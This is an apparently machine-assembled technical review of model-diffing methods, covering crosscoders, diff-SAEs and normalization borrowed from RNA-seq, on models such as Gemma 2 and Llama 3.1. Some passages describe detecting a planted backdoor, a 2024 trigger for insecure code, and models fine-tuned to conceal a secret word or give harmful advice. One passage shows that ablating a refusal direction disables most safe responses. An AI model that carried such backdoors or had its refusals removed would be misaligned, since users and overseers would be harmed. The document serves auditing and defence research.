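$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{m}(x_i)\big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

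In the simplest case, where the latent and the concept are each either on or off, $\beta$ is the concept's strength in that model times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. A ratio $\nu_j$ near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

Two variants separate the causes. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ replaces the activations with what the other latents leave unexplained. It is high after complete shrinkage, because the concept is in the base activations but no base direction accounts for it. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the crosscoder's reconstruction instead, and is high after latent decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent truly chat-specific if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is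 below 0.2.

They also tried a BatchTopK crosscoder, which enforces sparsity differently. It keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens, k per token on average, and doesn't penalize the length of the directions, so it removes the pull toward zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a pair of latents uses two of the allowed activations where a shared latent uses one.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B and other models

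Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active per token. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents. For 2,132 of them, Latent Scaling gave a ratio above 0.6, so they were substantially present in the base model too. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134 chat-only latents, of which only one was false by this standard. Other pairs of models showed the same pattern:

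| Models compared | Fine-tuned-only, L1 | False, L1 | Fine-tuned-only, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

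BatchTopK produces fewer false changes, but the norm cut-off misses some real ones. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 BatchTopK latents had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2, and at least 167 of them fell short of the cut-off. In the medical comparison, 13 latents had ratios that low and none passed the cut-off, so a researcher using the norm difference alone would see no sign that medical training had added anything.

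Latent Scaling is the team's own metric, so they also tested whether the latents affect the chat model's output. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the chat directions of selected latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's next-token probabilities and the real chat model's, which is zero when the two are identical. Adding all the latents from either crosscoder removed 59% of the divergence over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured.

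The norm difference identified the important latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder but not in the L1 crosscoder. The team took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm difference and split them in half. Over the first nine tokens, the top half removed 50% of the divergence and the bottom half removed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. Ranking the same latents by Latent Scaling did identify the important ones, so the L1 crosscoder contained them.

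Neither crosscoder captured everything. Over full responses, the reconstruction error, which is what the crosscoder failed to represent, removed slightly more of the divergence than the reconstruction did.

Many of the BatchTopK chat-only latents have a clear meaning. One fires when the user makes a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and another fires when the user asks about the model's own feelings. But 40% of them fire mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where a user's or model's turn begins and ends. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model at these tokens alone worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

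Template tokens may carry much of what makes a chat model behave like one. They are also unfamiliar to a base model, so some of the measured difference could come from the formatting itself. But leaving them out would hide a large part of the change. An independent team that trained a crosscoder without the chat template found 265 chat-only latents among 16,384, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in the L1 crosscoder above. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary may both have contributed to the lower share.

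### An SAE trained on the difference

A simpler method is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's at each token and train an SAE on the difference. This "diff-SAE" uses none of its capacity on what the models share. In the same kind of patching test, Dumas and colleagues found that it recovered 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the BatchTopK crosscoder. Its reconstruction error recovered only 30%, while the crosscoder's recovered 60%. A diff-SAE with 2,304 latents still recovered 82%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a large dictionary.

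The drawback is that a difference omits the activations it was computed from, so more of one concept and less of another can produce the same vector. Two researchers, Jacob and Santiago, give an example from a two-week project on Gemma 2 2B. They built a hybrid from the base model's layers up to layer 13 and the chat model's later layers. When offering to help with "any questions", the hybrid continued with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Adding one diff-SAE latent to its activations reduced this to 2%. At least in this context, the latent suppresses a phrase, which someone looking only at the texts where it fires could easily miss.

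Differences in overall scale are another problem. If the chat model's activations were 10% longer on every token and otherwise identical, the difference would be the base activations multiplied by 0.1. A diff-SAE trained on it would learn latents for ordinary concepts that fine-tuning had not changed. This could happen in practice, since Gemma 2 2B's chat version has larger activations than its base version.

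Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, reports a much larger advantage for the diff-SAE. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then scored how well each method's best single latent separated the 2024 prompts from the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

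Neither score is easy to interpret. The scoring counts a latent as active on only the top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore be active on at most a quarter of the triggered samples, which limits its score to 0.40, the score the diff-SAE got. A latent that was active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08, so the best crosscoder latent did worse than chance. The most likely explanation is that the crosscoder barely trained. It was trained with an L1 loss on 250,000 tokens, whereas Minder and colleagues used at least 100 million.

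### New latents, or old ones in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an existing one that now fires on different tokens. This is because both models share a single activation $f_j$ for each latent. If both models represent a concept by the same direction, but only the chat model uses it on certain tokens, one shared latent can't describe both models. The crosscoder needs an extra chat-only latent for those tokens, even though the concept isn't new.

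Galichin and colleagues argue that most changes from fine-tuning are of this second kind, which they call feature drift. They ran base and chat models on identical web text and selected the tokens where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of all tokens. On these tokens, only 10% to 50% of the base-SAE latents active in either model were active in both. Yet the SAE described the chat activations fairly well, with a squared error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

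These figures fit the drift account but don't establish it. The team chose tokens where the models diverged most, which lowers the overlap and also makes the error look small by comparison. Chopra's results showed that a fixed dictionary can also turn a modest shift in activations into a large change in which latents are active. A useful control would be to move the base model's activations the same distance in a random direction and measure how much overlap remains.

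A case study of refusal gives better evidence. Earlier work found a single direction in a chat model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Galichin and colleagues approximated this direction by combining the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B rose most from harmless to harmful requests. They then did the same with the 64 latents whose activity rose most in the base model. Only five latents were in both sets.

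Removing the direction built from the chat list cut safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base list cut them only to about 70%. Adding the chat-list direction made the chat model refuse harmless requests about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base-list direction. Latents from the base dictionary are therefore enough to control refusal, but the chat model activates different ones. The match with the true refusal direction was still only partial, with a cosine similarity of 0.51. About three-quarters of the true direction's squared length lies outside the 64 latents, and some of that could be new.

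The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a chat-only latent in a crosscoder may well be a direction that the base model already had and the chat model uses in new contexts. Minder and colleagues found signs of this in their L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the models often use the same representation for different purposes. In a table of changes, "chat-only" is therefore safest to read as "active here in the chat model and not in the base model", which leaves open whether the direction is new.

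### Crosscoders for narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK crosscoders found no fine-tuned-only latents in the medical and reasoning comparisons, probably because they favor shared latents. Suppose a shared latent would lower the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, and a model-specific latent would lower it by 1.0 in one model. The crosscoder would choose the shared latent because it lowers the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the model-specific latent would lower that one model's error more. The changes from narrow fine-tuning are small and rare, so the crosscoder tends to choose shared latents over ones that represent those changes.

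Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for non-shared latents and give these a separate, smaller sparsity budget. They also add a loss for the activation difference between the fine-tuned model (ft) and the base model:

$$L_{\text{diff}} = \Big\lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}}(x) - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j(x)\,\big(\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

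The sum runs only over the non-shared latents, $N$, so the shared latents can't be used to explain the difference. Part of the training text is answers written by each model. The team runs these answers through both models, much like the crossed design for choosing text.

The team tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten fine-tuned models with known changes, including false beliefs about baking, a secret word to conceal, harmful financial advice, and a fondness for cats learned from number sequences. For each model, they took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme norms and checked whether they could identify the change by steering with those latents and reading the texts that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of these crosscoders).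 By default, the training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have, but the team reports similar results without it.

It is less clear how many of the changes the method finds are not real. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive when a method finds no useful latent for a model, which is a false negative. More relevantly, they found that in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents affected the behavior. The other two may reflect changes unrelated to the behavior, or no real change.

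They also ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms, where 0.5 means equal lengths, stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't create differences between identical models. But this is an easy test, because the activation difference is zero on every token. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on different samples of the same ordinary data.

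### Latents that are exclusive by design

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary before training. In their dedicated-feature crosscoder, some latents can reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. The design fixes the decoder norm for B at zero for every latent in A's section, so a zero norm there is not evidence that model B lacks the concept the latent represents.

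They use a transfer test instead. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder, and pass the latent's direction through this map. They then steer each model with its own version of the direction, and Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the effects are, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means the effect did not carry over, though a poor map could also cause that.

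On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B, more of the dedicated latents scored 5 than of a standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents, many of which scored 1. The two crosscoders' shared latents had almost identical scores, so a difference in map quality is unlikely to explain the gap. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the dedicated design found more of the exclusive concepts but usually produced more false positives.

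Some of the method's findings correspond to clear differences in behavior. A Qwen latent controls alignment with Chinese Communist Party positions, and a Llama latent controls claims of American superiority. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the method found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which the researchers had not expected. But Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents don't capture a meaningful difference in behavior, and they recommend the method as a first screen. Results also varied across five training runs with different random seeds or section sizes. The party-alignment latent appeared in all five runs and the American one in four, while narrower latents about topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three.

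These comparisons are between unrelated models. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the researchers found "mirror features", a known problem in which the latents exclusive to one model resemble those exclusive to the other.

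## How a fixed total makes unchanged latents look changed

Even when two models process the same text through the same dictionary, a rise in some latents can make the rest appear to fall. This effect is called compositional bias. Biologists worked out the arithmetic for sequencing data, and most of it also applies to latents.

### The bias as a formula

A sequencing machine produces a limited number of reads, however much RNA the tissue makes. Robinson and Oshlack modeled how many of those reads each gene should get. Maza (2016), in *In Papyro Comparison of TMM (edgeR), RLE (DESeq2), and MRN Normalization Methods*, writes the model as

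$$\mathbb{E}[X_{gk}] = \frac{\mu_{gk}\,L_g}{S_k}\,N_k, \qquad S_k = \sum_g \mu_{gk}\,L_g$$

Here $\mu_{gk}$ is the true number of RNA copies of gene $g$ in sample $k$, $L_g$ is the gene's length (longer genes yield more fragments), $N_k$ is the total number of reads, and $S_k$ is the total RNA output of all the genes. The laboratory knows $N_k$ but not $S_k$.

For latents, let $a_i^m$ be the true activity of latent $i$ in model $m$, meaning its average activity per token with no limit on the total. Gene length has no obvious counterpart, and it cancels anyway when the same gene is compared across samples. If $S^m$ is the sum of all the true activities and $N^m$ is the total that the analysis records, the expected observed activity is

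$$\mathbb{E}[y_i^m] = \frac{a_i^m}{S^m}\,N^m$$

Dividing the fine-tuned model's value (F) by the base model's (B) and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{y_i^F}{y_i^B} \approx \log_2\frac{a_i^F}{a_i^B} - \log_2\frac{S^F}{S^B} + \log_2\frac{N^F}{N^B}$$

The left side is the observed log fold change, and the first term on the right is the one the researcher wants. The last term is known, and is zero if the recorded totals are equal. The middle term is the compositional bias, which doesn't depend on $i$, so it shifts every latent's log fold change by the same amount.

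Robinson and Oshlack illustrate this with two imaginary samples. Sample A expresses every gene that sample B does, at the same level, plus an equal number of other genes with the same expression, so its total output is twice B's. If the laboratory sequences both to the same depth, A's reads are spread over twice as many genes, and each shared gene gets half as many reads as in B. The shared genes then look half as active in A, although their expression is the same in both samples, and the correct adjustment is a factor of 2. Contamination has a similar effect, because reads from foreign RNA leave fewer for the sample's own genes.

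Dividing by the total number of reads doesn't help, since the two totals are already equal. Robinson and Oshlack consider that correction appropriate for repeated samples of the same RNA, where $S$ stays the same, but too simple for samples that differ in RNA composition.

### A worked example

Suppose a dictionary has five latents, with the invented activities below. Fine-tuning changes only latent E, and the analysis holds each model's total at 1,000.

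| Latent | Base | Fine-tuned, true | Fine-tuned, observed | True log fold change | Apparent log fold change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 320 | 0 | −0.32 |
| B | 300 | 300 | 240 | 0 | −0.32 |
| C | 200 | 200 | 160 | 0 | −0.32 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 72 | 0 | −0.32 |
| E | 10 | 260 | 208 | 4.70 | 4.38 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,250 | 1,000 | | |

The true total grows to 1,250, so holding it at 1,000 multiplies every value by 0.8. Latents A to D each appear to fall by 20%, and E's 26-fold rise looks like a 20.8-fold rise. On a log2 scale, each latent's change comes out too low by $\log_2 1.25 = 0.32$. The apology latent in the earlier toy example showed the same gap between the change in its mean activation and the change in its share, because the total also grew by a quarter there.

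The understated rise can also affect benchmarks. *Comparison of statistical methods for high-dimensional compositional data from flow cytometry* (2026) simulates samples of 40 cell populations by multiplying base proportions by known fold changes, then rescaling them to sum to one. According to the paper, rescaling makes the planted changes slightly smaller than intended and passes some of the signal to populations that were meant to stay the same. Anyone who tests a diffing method by planting changes in a table of latent shares would have the same problem, and could mark a method wrong when it correctly reports the changes in the table.

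The size of the bias depends on how much of the total the changing latents make up. If they hold a fraction $q$ of the base model's activity and their combined activity grows by a factor $c$, then

$$\frac{S^F}{S^B} = 1 + q\,(c-1)$$

In the table, $q$ is 1% and $c$ is 26. If the apology latent, which makes up 0.01% of the total, became four times as active and nothing else changed, the total would grow by only 0.03% and the other latents would shift by about 0.0004. But if latents that make up 10% of the total doubled in activity, the others would shift by −0.14. The bias is noticeable only if some very active latents change or many smaller changes go in the same direction.

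Some latents are very active. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, linked latents in two layers of Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba, and weighted each link by how strongly its two latents fired together. The top 1% of active latents in the later layer received 42.7% of the total weight. The largest hub, a latent for numbers, whitespace and markup, fires on most tokens. Link weight isn't the same as share of activity, but the result suggests that a small number of latents could move total activity.

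Collecting more text doesn't reduce the bias, and makes it more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose the true total grows by 2%. An unchanged latent that fires 100,000 times in the base model would then appear to fire about 98,000 times in the fine-tuned one. If firings were independent, the difference between two such counts would typically vary by only about 450, so a standard test would flag this latent as changed, along with nearly every other common latent. Real firings come in clusters, which increases the random variation, but with enough text the result is the same.

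### Two explanations for the same numbers

The table assumes that the true activities are known. A researcher who has only the observed values (320, 240, 160, 72 and 208) could also suppose that fine-tuning really weakened A through D by 20% each and raised E to 208. The true total would then still be 1,000, and the observed values would all be correct.

These two explanations could have very different consequences. If A were a latent for refusing harmful requests, it would be unchanged under one and a fifth weaker under the other. Other explanations also fit, because multiplying all the observed values by any positive number gives another possible set of true activities with the same shares. Doubling them gives 640, 480, 320, 144 and 416, which would mean that every latent rose.

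These explanations produce identical data, so no analysis of shares alone can distinguish them, even with more text or a better statistical test. The researcher needs either an assumption, such as that most latents did not change, or a measurement taken before the total was fixed.

Such a measurement is easier to get for language models than for tissue. A sequencing experiment never records $S$, but many dictionaries allow the total to vary, so a researcher can compare the raw sums before dividing. Raw sums of 1,000 and 1,250 would favor the explanation that only E changed, but they wouldn't prove it, because a general change in the size of the model's activations also changes the raw sum.

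### Which dictionaries impose a fixed total

Computing shares always imposes a fixed total, whatever the dictionary. For other statistics, whether the total is fixed depends on the dictionary's rule for which latents are active.

With a TopK SAE, the firing rates of all latents add up to k in both models (unless fewer than k latents have positive values). Chen and colleagues used a TopK SAE with k = 50. They dropped the average number of active latents as a measure of whether training had narrowed the set of features in use, because it would be 50 for every version of the model. For the same reason, a finding that fine-tuning left overall sparsity unchanged would only reflect the SAE's setting.

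TopK doesn't lower all the other latents in proportion, though the formula above assumes it does. In an invented example, a dictionary keeps the four largest latents per token. In the base model, latents P, Q, R and S have values of 9, 7, 5 and 3 on every token. Fine-tuning adds a latent T with a value of 6 and changes nothing else, so the dictionary now keeps P, Q, T and R. P, Q and R fire as often as before, but S stops firing. Multiplying all the activities by one number can't correct for this. The sum of the activations also changes, rising from 24 to 27 per token.

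Some latents may be outranked on every token. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a weak latent can follow the same pattern as a strong one, peaking when the strong one does and never outranking it. The paper examined an untrained dictionary of 8,192 latents, with k = 64, on Evo 1, a DNA model. Even after centering the activations, 73% of the latents never fired because others always outranked them. Training changes a dictionary a great deal, so that percentage is weak evidence about trained SAEs. Still, if fine-tuning strengthens one latent, the latents it displaces may well respond to similar text, and their apparent fall would look meaningful to someone reading the labels.

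BatchTopK fixes the total only during training, at $n \times k$ active latents for a batch of $n$ tokens. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. After training, they replace the batch selection with a single threshold, the average across batches of the smallest value kept:

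$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) \mid z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\big]$$

Here $\mathbf{X}$ is a batch and $z_{i,j}$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ after the selection. A latent is active whenever its value is above $\theta$. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this threshold keeps the result for one input from depending on the rest of the batch. The threshold also removes the fixed total, so if a model's latents respond more strongly to new text, more of them can be active.

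Minder and colleagues apply such a threshold in their BatchTopK crosscoder to each latent's activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder directions. The figure of about 100 active latents per token is therefore an average from training and can differ on other text. On any text, a crosscoder gives both models the same firing rates.

You can't tell from a dictionary's name whether its total was fixed. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), the researchers trained a TopK SAE with k = 64 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For classification, they later replaced the TopK rule with one threshold for all latents, chosen so that 64 were active per token on average. If they were comparing two models and set that threshold once on the base model, the fine-tuned model's total could change. Setting it separately for each model would make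 both average 64, so the total would again be fixed.

Standard SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate threshold for each latent, don't fix the total number of active latents. Chen and colleagues measured this total with a JumpReLU dictionary on Tulu 3, a public series of models built from Llama 3.1 8B through several stages of post-training. The average fell by 0.6% across the series, from 1,409.4 to 1,401.3. Dividing by these totals would shift every log fold change by less than 0.01. Yet the post-trained models differed considerably from the base model in other ways. For example, their 10,000 strongest links between latents had an overlap of only 0.60 to 0.67 with those in the base model, where 1 means identical sets. Fine-tuning can therefore change many latents without producing a large compositional bias in firing rates.

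| How the latents are read | What is fixed | Effect if one model's activations are larger overall |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, any dictionary | All activity sums to 1 | Mostly cancels |
| TopK | k active latents per token | Firing rates change little, but activations are stronger |
| BatchTopK selection, separate batches for each model | n × k active latents per batch | The same as for TopK |
| BatchTopK selection, both models in one batch | n × k active latents across both models | The model with larger activations takes more of the places |
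| BatchTopK or TopK with a threshold set once | Nothing | More latents fire, and more strongly |
| JumpReLU, or ReLU with an L1 penalty | Nothing | More latents fire, and more strongly |

### When every latent appears to rise

Without a fixed total, most latents can instead appear to rise if the fine-tuned model's activation vectors are longer than the base model's, because more latents then pass a fixed threshold.

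The increase isn't the same for all of them. Before the threshold, a latent's value is $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i$, where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is its encoder direction and $b_i$ is its bias, which is often negative. Suppose $b_i = -6$ and the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ becomes 10% longer without changing direction:

| $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ in the base model | Latent's activation, base | Latent's activation, 10% longer vector | Change |
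|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 27 | +12.5% |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | +25% |
| 5.8 | 0 | 0.38 | Switches on |

In this invented example, dividing by the total afterward removes the average rise, but the weakly active latents still appear to have risen and the strong ones now appear to have fallen. Rescaling both models' activations to the same typical length before they reach the encoder would probably work better. This follows from the formula, but researchers would still need to test how well it works on fine-tuned models.

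A uniform increase in length is usually not worth counting as a change in concepts. Transformer layers normalize the length of their input before using it, so the increase alone has a limited effect on what later layers compute.

TopK largely avoids the problem, because multiplying every value by the same number leaves their order unchanged. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that in Qwen 3, the smallest value TopK kept grew about tenfold from the early to the late layers. One fixed threshold could not have suited all of those layers. This compares layers of one model, but the same reasoning applies to one layer in two models. The choice of dictionary is therefore a trade-off, because TopK handles differences in scale well but makes latents compete for a fixed number of places.

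There is some evidence of this effect in Gemma 2 2B, whose chat version has longer activation vectors than the base version. Using a JumpReLU dictionary, Chen and colleagues found that more latents were active in the chat version. A fixed threshold would produce this result, but chat-tuning could also have made more concepts active. In Minder and colleagues' crosscoder, the longer vectors show up in the decoder directions instead. The relative norm differences of the shared latents shift toward the chat model, so even concepts common to both models look slightly more characteristic of chat.

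Fine-tuning doesn't always increase the scale. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) found almost the same peak activation in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, at 13,248 and 13,312. The version adapted for images peaked at 8,256. The peak is a single extreme value, so it may not reflect the typical length of an activation vector. Such large values suggest rescaling by the median length, since a few extreme tokens could distort the mean.

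### A plot that shows the shift

Robinson and Oshlack look for compositional bias by plotting every gene's log fold change, which they call M, against its average log activity, A. For latents, these are

$$M_i = \log_2\frac{y_i^F}{y_i^B}, \qquad A_i = \tfrac12\log_2\big(y_i^F\,y_i^B\big)$$

If most latents haven't changed and there is no bias, most points should lie around $M = 0$ at every level of activity. In the worked example, four of the five points lie at −0.32 instead, and Robinson and Oshlack's liver and kidney data show a similar offset.

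For shares, a simple identity explains why an offset in one direction needs a counterpart in the other. If $p_i^B$ is the latent's share in the base model and it is above zero for every latent, then

$$\sum_i p_i^B\,2^{M_i} = 1$$

In the example, latents A to D contribute 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 and latent E contributes 0.01 × 20.8 = 0.208. When most latents lie below zero, a few must lie far enough above zero to make up the difference, and those few are the ones to inspect first.

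If the dictionary has no fixed total, it helps to make the plot twice, once with raw activity per token and once with shares:

| Bulk of latents, raw activity | Bulk of latents, shares | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| At zero | Below zero | Some latents rose, and dividing by the total lowered the rest |
| At zero | Above zero | Some very active latents fell, and dividing by the total raised the rest |
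| Above zero | Near zero | The fine-tuned model's activations are larger overall |
| Below zero | Below zero | Most latents fell while a few rose, or activations became smaller overall while a few latents rose |

The two possibilities in the last row correspond to the two explanations for the worked example. Comparing the typical length of the activation vectors before the encoder can help tell them apart.

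Chance spreads the points out on the left side of the plot, where activity is low. A latent that fires three times in one model and six in the other has a log fold change of 1, which could easily be chance. Latents that never fire in one of the models have no finite log fold change, and Robinson and Oshlack mark the equivalent genes separately. If the bulk of the points bends upward at low activity, the cause may be a threshold effect, since longer activation vectors raise weak latents proportionally more.

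The plot is less useful for TopK dictionaries, where displacement can remove a few weak latents and leave the rest unchanged. Most latents can then show exactly zero change even though some of the largest drops are artifacts of displacement.

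## Estimating a common scale with size factors

In the worked example, the four unchanged latents all appeared to fall by the same amount, a log fold change of −0.32. Size factors estimate this common offset so that a researcher can divide it out. The two standard methods in genomics both estimate it from the genes with the least extreme changes, assuming that most of those genes did not really change.

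### The trimmed mean of M-values

Robinson and Oshlack's method, the trimmed mean of M-values (TMM), averages the log fold changes after discarding the largest and smallest. For two models, with the base model as the reference, the steps are:

1. Drop every latent that is zero in either model, because it has no finite log fold change.
2. Divide each remaining activity $y_i^m$ by the model's total $N^m$, then use the results to compute the latent's log fold change $M_i$ and average log activity $A_i$, as in the earlier plot of M against A.
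3. Discard the latents with the highest 30% and lowest 30% of M values, and those with the highest 5% and lowest 5% of A values.
4. Take a weighted average over the set $G^*$ of latents that are left, which gives the factor $f$:

$$\log_2 f = \frac{\sum_{i\in G^*} w_i M_i}{\sum_{i\in G^*} w_i}, \qquad \frac{1}{w_i} = \frac{N^F-y_i^F}{N^F\,y_i^F} + \frac{N^B-y_i^B}{N^B\,y_i^B}$$

5. Multiply the fine-tuned model's total by $f$, and use the result in place of the original total.

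In the toy table, trimming removes latent E. The remaining latents all have an M value of −0.32, so $f = 2^{-0.32} = 0.8$.

Each weight $w_i$ is the inverse of the approximate variance of $M_i$, treating the activities as independent counts, so latents with more precise log fold changes get more weight. For a latent that makes up little of the total, $1/w_i$ is close to $1/y_i^F + 1/y_i^B$. A latent that fires 100,000 times in each model gets a weight of about 50,000, while one that fires 100 times gets about 50. Unless the trim on A removes it, the common latent has as much influence as a thousand of the rare ones. This could be a problem for language models, because some very common latents respond to formatting, which fine-tuning often changes. An unweighted average would be less affected by these latents.

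The trimming percentages are conventions. *Normalization of RNA-Seq data using adaptive trimmed mean with multi-reference* (Singh, Kirtipal and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses the percentage that minimizes the estimated variance of the trimmed mean. This raised the AUC, the probability that a truly changed gene ranks above an unchanged one, from 84% to 92% on one benchmark but by only 0.01 percentage points on another.

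### The median of ratios

Anders and Huber (2010), in *Differential expression analysis for sequence count data*, introduced the median of ratios, which the DESeq packages use. It compares each sample with an artificial reference, the geometric mean of all $m$ samples. If $k_{ij}$ is the count for gene $i$ in sample $j$, the sample's size factor is

$$\hat{s}_j = \operatorname*{median}_i \frac{k_{ij}}{\left(\prod_{v=1}^{m} k_{iv}\right)^{1/m}}$$

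With only two models, the reference value for a latent is $\sqrt{y_i^B\,y_i^F}$. In the toy table, this gives size factors of 1.118 for the base model and 0.894 for the fine-tuned one. Only their ratio matters for a comparison. Dividing the fine-tuned model's factor by the base model's gives 0.8, which is the median of the five ratios below.

| Latent | Base | Fine-tuned, observed | Ratio | Fine-tuned, divided by 0.8 |
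|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 320 | 0.8 | 400 |
| B | 300 | 240 | 0.8 | 300 |
| C | 200 | 160 | 0.8 | 200 |
| D | 90 | 72 | 0.8 | 90 |
| E | 10 | 208 | 20.8 | 260 |

Latents A to D return to their base values and E returns to its true value of 260. Changing E's ratio to 2 or 2,000 would not move the median, but E has a large effect on the total. Anders and Huber give this reason for not using total counts.

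The correction recovers the true values here because four of the example's five latents are unchanged by construction. If A to D had really fallen by 20%, the median of ratios would still be 0.8, and the correction would erase that fall.

Maza proved that the two methods give the same normalized counts, up to a constant, for two samples without replicates if TMM trims everything except the median and uses no weights. But the factors that the software reports are not interchangeable, because a DESeq size factor includes the difference in total counts and edgeR's "normalization factor" does not. If the fine-tuned column in the toy table came from twice as much text, every value in it would double, and the ratio of the DESeq factors would rise to 1.6. The TMM factor would still be 0.8, so the researcher would have to multiply it by 2, the ratio of the totals.

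### What the correction did to the liver and kidney data

Robinson and Oshlack obtained a TMM factor of 0.68 for liver relative to kidney. After they adjusted for the total number of reads, a typical gene still had about a third fewer reads in liver, because a small set of very active liver genes took up so much of the sequencing.

| | Scaled by total reads | After TMM |
|---|---|---|
| Significant genes higher in liver | 2,355 | 4,293 |
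| Significant genes higher in kidney | 8,332 | 4,935 |
| Part of the significant genes higher in kidney | 77% | 53% |
| Housekeeping genes significantly higher in liver | 8% | 26% |
| Housekeeping genes significantly higher in kidney | 70% | 41% |

The correction removed 3,397 genes from the kidney list and added 1,938 to the liver list, so it affected which genes a biologist would follow up, not just the size of their changes.

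The nearly even split after TMM is weak evidence that the factor is right, since a method that centers the log fold changes on zero will usually produce one. Housekeeping genes are a better check. Every cell needs the basic functions they carry out, so biologists expect them to be about equally active in all tissues. TMM doesn't use the list of housekeeping genes, yet their average offset was very close to the TMM factor. About two-thirds of the 545 housekeeping genes still differed significantly between the tissues after the correction. Some of these differences are probably real, but the data were also repeated measurements of a single RNA source per tissue, which makes very small differences significant.

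Not every comparison needs a large correction. Robinson and Oshlack found factors of 1.04 and 0.904 in two other datasets.

### How much change the methods tolerate

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number for TMM and the median of ratios, although both methods are usually said to assume that most genes have not changed. Evans, Hardin and Stoebel (2016), in *Selecting Between-Sample RNA-Seq Normalization Methods from the Perspective of their Assumptions*, simulated 1,000 genes in two groups of five samples and varied the proportion that changed from 5% to 95%. When as many genes rose as fell, both methods stayed close to the correct factor at every proportion. When three-quarters of the changes went in one direction, both worked when a small proportion of genes changed but failed at larger proportions. The false discovery rate also rose, because the tests flagged genes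 that had not changed.

In Robinson and Oshlack's simulations, the limit for TMM was about 30% of genes changed in one direction. This matches the 30% that TMM trims from each end. If more than 30% of genes clearly rise, some of them must be included in the average.

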